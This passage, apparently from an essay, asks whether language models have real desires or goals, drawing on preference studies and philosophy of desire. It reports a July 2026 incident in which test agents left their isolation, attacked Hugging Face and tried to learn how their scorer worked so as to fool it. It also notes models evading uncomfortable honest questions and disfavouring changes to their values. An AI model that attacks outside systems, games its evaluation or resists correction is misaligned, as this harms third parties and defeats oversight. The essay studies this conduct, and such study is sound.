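| Offering an outcome the model ranked high, compared with one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Urging the model to do its best | 76.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
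| Attaching a harmful outcome, compared with none | 40.5% |

The first figure is no different from chance. Getting something it had ranked highly did not make a model try harder, although the models could have done better work, since they did when someone urged them to. Outcomes did have some effect, because a harmful one made their work worse. But Zhou and Ackerman had picked harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid.

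Other evidence is mixed. According to Zhou and Ackerman, Slama and colleagues (2026) found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers on standard tests of preference with their play in strategic games. The answers did not consistently account for how the models played, but estimates based on one game helped predict the same models' play in others, so their behaviour had some consistency that the tests did not capture.

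The models' preferences for outcomes seem to be, at most, like those of someone who always chooses vanilla over strawberry but wouldn't cross the road for it. Hunger counts as a drive partly because a hungry person will cross the road, pay, or ask a stranger for directions to get food. The models' preferences for tasks are better supported, because the models at least began the work they had chosen.

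### What the July agents were after

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test on many agents, language models set up to carry out tasks on a computer. By mistake, some of the tasks were impossible to complete. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 of these took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

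OpenAI at first reported that the agents had broken in to steal the test's solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. But in August, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the program scoring their work operated. The agents could already work out the answers, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them, and they hoped to learn enough about it to fool it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not set up any such check.

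On this account, the agents wanted a passing score, so they wanted to fool the scorer, and they attacked to find out how it worked. OpenAI hadn't asked for any of those steps, but each was a means to a passing score, which is also what training on task success rewards. The attack is therefore strong evidence that models can develop dangerous instrumental goals, but much weaker evidence that these models had acquired a new final goal.

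Some of what the agents did is harder to explain this way. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gives her personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She writes that agents often helped each other even when this did nothing for their own task. To help the group learn, several volunteered for experiments that risked making them fail, and agents pressured each other to accept such sacrifices. Agents often expressed great excitement when they discovered the others.

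The agents' behavior could have causes other than a need to belong. An agent with an impossible task has good reason to be excited about finding a thousand others in the same position. The agents may also have been imitating human teams, since the text they learned from describes many people who make sacrifices for their comrades. Or they may have learned during training that cooperation leads to success, and then cooperated even when it didn't help them. To test for a need to belong, researchers could give agents tasks they can easily solve alone and see whether they still seek out other agents.

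The evidence about motives is also limited because the investigators relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, which may leave out some of what influenced them. There was so much of this reasoning that the investigators had to use other AI agents for much of the analysis, and METR describes those agents as often unreliable. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to investigate how training produces the motives behind such incidents, which would help decide between these explanations.

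### Means, ends and power

Almost any final goal can lead an agent to some of the same instrumental goals. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) examines the claim that power is one of them. He calls a goal convergent, roughly, if an agent with randomly generated final goals would be more likely than not to pursue it.

Suppose an agent must go through one of two doors. Behind the left door it can cure a disease or write a symphony, and behind the right door it can only make paperclips. If we know nothing about what the agent wants, each of the three is equally likely to be its favourite, so there is a two-in-three chance that it will go left. Going left keeps more options open, which is a simple form of power, but the agent can prefer it without wanting power for its own sake.

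Tarsney concludes that the claim has some truth but may not predict much. If one action would give an agent money and another would give it information, we may not be able to say which gives it more power without knowing what it wants. The claim is more useful when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, because an agent that could bring about any outcome could bring about the one it most wants.

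His argument assumes that the agent has stable final goals and always chooses what best serves them on average. A model whose values change when it starts writing a video script does not fit this description well. But the July agents kept working towards a passing score for days, so a model may fit it better during a long task than when it answers a questionnaire.

A model may therefore resist being switched off or gather money without having an unintended final goal. Hume's test for a means applies here too. If someone had convinced the July agents that the scorer looked only at their answers, they would have had no reason to carry out an attack to fool it. Agents that attacked anyway would have had some other goal.

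Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect models to develop new final goals. They make part of their case in *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book about the dangers of AI. They argue that companies will train models on increasingly hard problems, such as curing cancer. Solving these takes persistence and planning, so training will strengthen both, but the models may not use them to pursue the goal the company intended. Natural selection, for example, gave people a separate desire for hot meals instead of a single drive to have descendants. Desires like this serve the original goal until those who have them become clever enough to satisfy them without achieving it, as people do when they use contraception.

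The July attack fits the first half of this argument, because the agents were extremely persistent in a way nobody had asked for. It is less clear evidence for the second half, because they were pursuing something so close to what their training had rewarded. Unlike natural selection, developers can test a model and retrain it if they dislike what they find. That helps only if they can distinguish a model that wants to do good work from one that wants a good score, and the two behave the same way as long as the scorer is accurate.

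### Three theories and one model

Philosophers disagree about what a desire is. If a model has finished its training and reliably chooses to write metaphors when it could be sorting words, it has a desire under some of their theories but not under others.

On the first theory, to want something is to be disposed to bring it about. The model is disposed to end up writing metaphors, so it wants to write them, at least weakly. But a high ranking isn't always a desire on this theory. If a model ranks saving some people's lives very highly but doesn't write a better essay when doing so would save them, it lacks much of the disposition the theory requires.

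The philosopher Timothy Schroeder defended a second theory in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004). He thinks that to want something is to treat it as a reward, so that representing it as having happened contributes to a signal that drives learning. A girl who wants her mother to smile will, when she sees a smile, learn to repeat what led to it. The released model's weights no longer change, so it can't learn from its choices in this way. On this theory it probably doesn't want to write metaphors, however often it chooses to. The reward signal during training came from outside the model, but if we count the model and the scoring program as one system, that system may have wanted high scores.

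This verdict is a little hard to believe. Imagine a woman whose brain stops learning from rewards at noon. At one o'clock she walks to the canteen as usual and is annoyed to find it closed. She surely wanted lunch. Schroeder could say that her brain still treats food as a reward, even though the reward signal no longer has any effect, but a language model may never have treated anything as a reward in this way.

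On the third theory, wanting something depends on how one feels about it. In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, creatures that are rooted to the ground and can't act but hope for sunshine and are disappointed by rain. If they have desires, then desire doesn't require a disposition to act. Whether the model wants to write metaphors would then depend on whether it feels anything when it gets to write one. Its own reports don't settle this, because a model trained to predict human text would write about enjoying its work whether or not it did. Wang and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences.

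Some researchers think that training doesn't produce desires on any plausible theory of desire. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that a language model has no preferences or motivations. In their view, training on ratings "merely adjusts statistical tendencies" and teaches a model to behave as if it had preferences. They add that human motives involve emotion and often stem from concerns such as the fear of death. Their position is close to Boden's, and to the view that only something vulnerable can want anything.

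Quattrociocchi and colleagues are right that a reward in training doesn't automatically become a goal of the model. But by writing "merely", they assume what they need to show. When a child learns to like chess, her experience adjusts the connections between her neurons, and we still say she really likes it. We need to know what the adjustments produced in the model. If they produced only a habit of writing agreeable sentences, Quattrociocchi and colleagues are right. It is harder to describe the July agents this way, since they made plans, tried other approaches when these failed and kept the same end in view. On the first theory they had a goal, though they may have felt nothing about it.

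### Could the values be the model's own?

On Frankfurt's account, a desire is a person's own if she endorses it. Mazeika and colleagues tested something that looks like endorsement. They took pairs of outcomes a model had ranked, described a future in which it would rank them the other way round, and asked it to compare that future with other outcomes. The larger the model, the lower it tended to rank futures that reversed its strongest preferences. This resembles the attitude of the nurse who would refuse a pill that made her indifferent to thanks. But these were again choices between descriptions, and the team stresses that they don't show current models actively resisting changes to their values.

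History is a harder test, because training has most of the features that make manipulated people seem unfree. The developers have a plan, the model can't refuse, and the same process shapes both its values and whatever it would use to judge them. The first stage of training doesn't bypass the model's judgement, because the model has none yet. In this respect a new model is like the man whom the goddess Diana designed as a zygote. Retraining a finished model is more like what the psychologists did to Sally in her sleep. Mazeika and colleagues propose retraining models so that their preferences match those of a simulated assembly of citizens. This may well improve a model's values, but it wouldn't make them any more the model's own.

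Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. Anthropic accepts that Claude's character comes from training, but points out that everyone's character comes from somewhere. It hopes that Claude's actions and attitudes can coherently express who Claude is, in a way Claude endorses, and that Claude's choices can be its own in that sense. This is much closer to Frankfurt's view than to Strawson's demand that people create themselves. Anthropic also admits that Claude's agreement with the constitution is not strong evidence that the constitution is right, because training on the document helped produce that agreement.

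This is a reasonable position, because nobody chose the standards they first used to judge their desires. But if training can produce a statement of agreement directly, the statement may have no connection with what the model does. Human endorsement has the same weakness, which is why it mattered what the accountant did at lunch as well as how ashamed he was. The 20 models that tended to avoid questions with unwelcome honest answers included several Claude models. If one of them writes that it values honesty and then chooses the easier question, it is at best like the accountant during the years when he kept laughing. To show that the value is its own, it would have to start choosing the uncomfortable question, including in contexts that its developers never trained it on.
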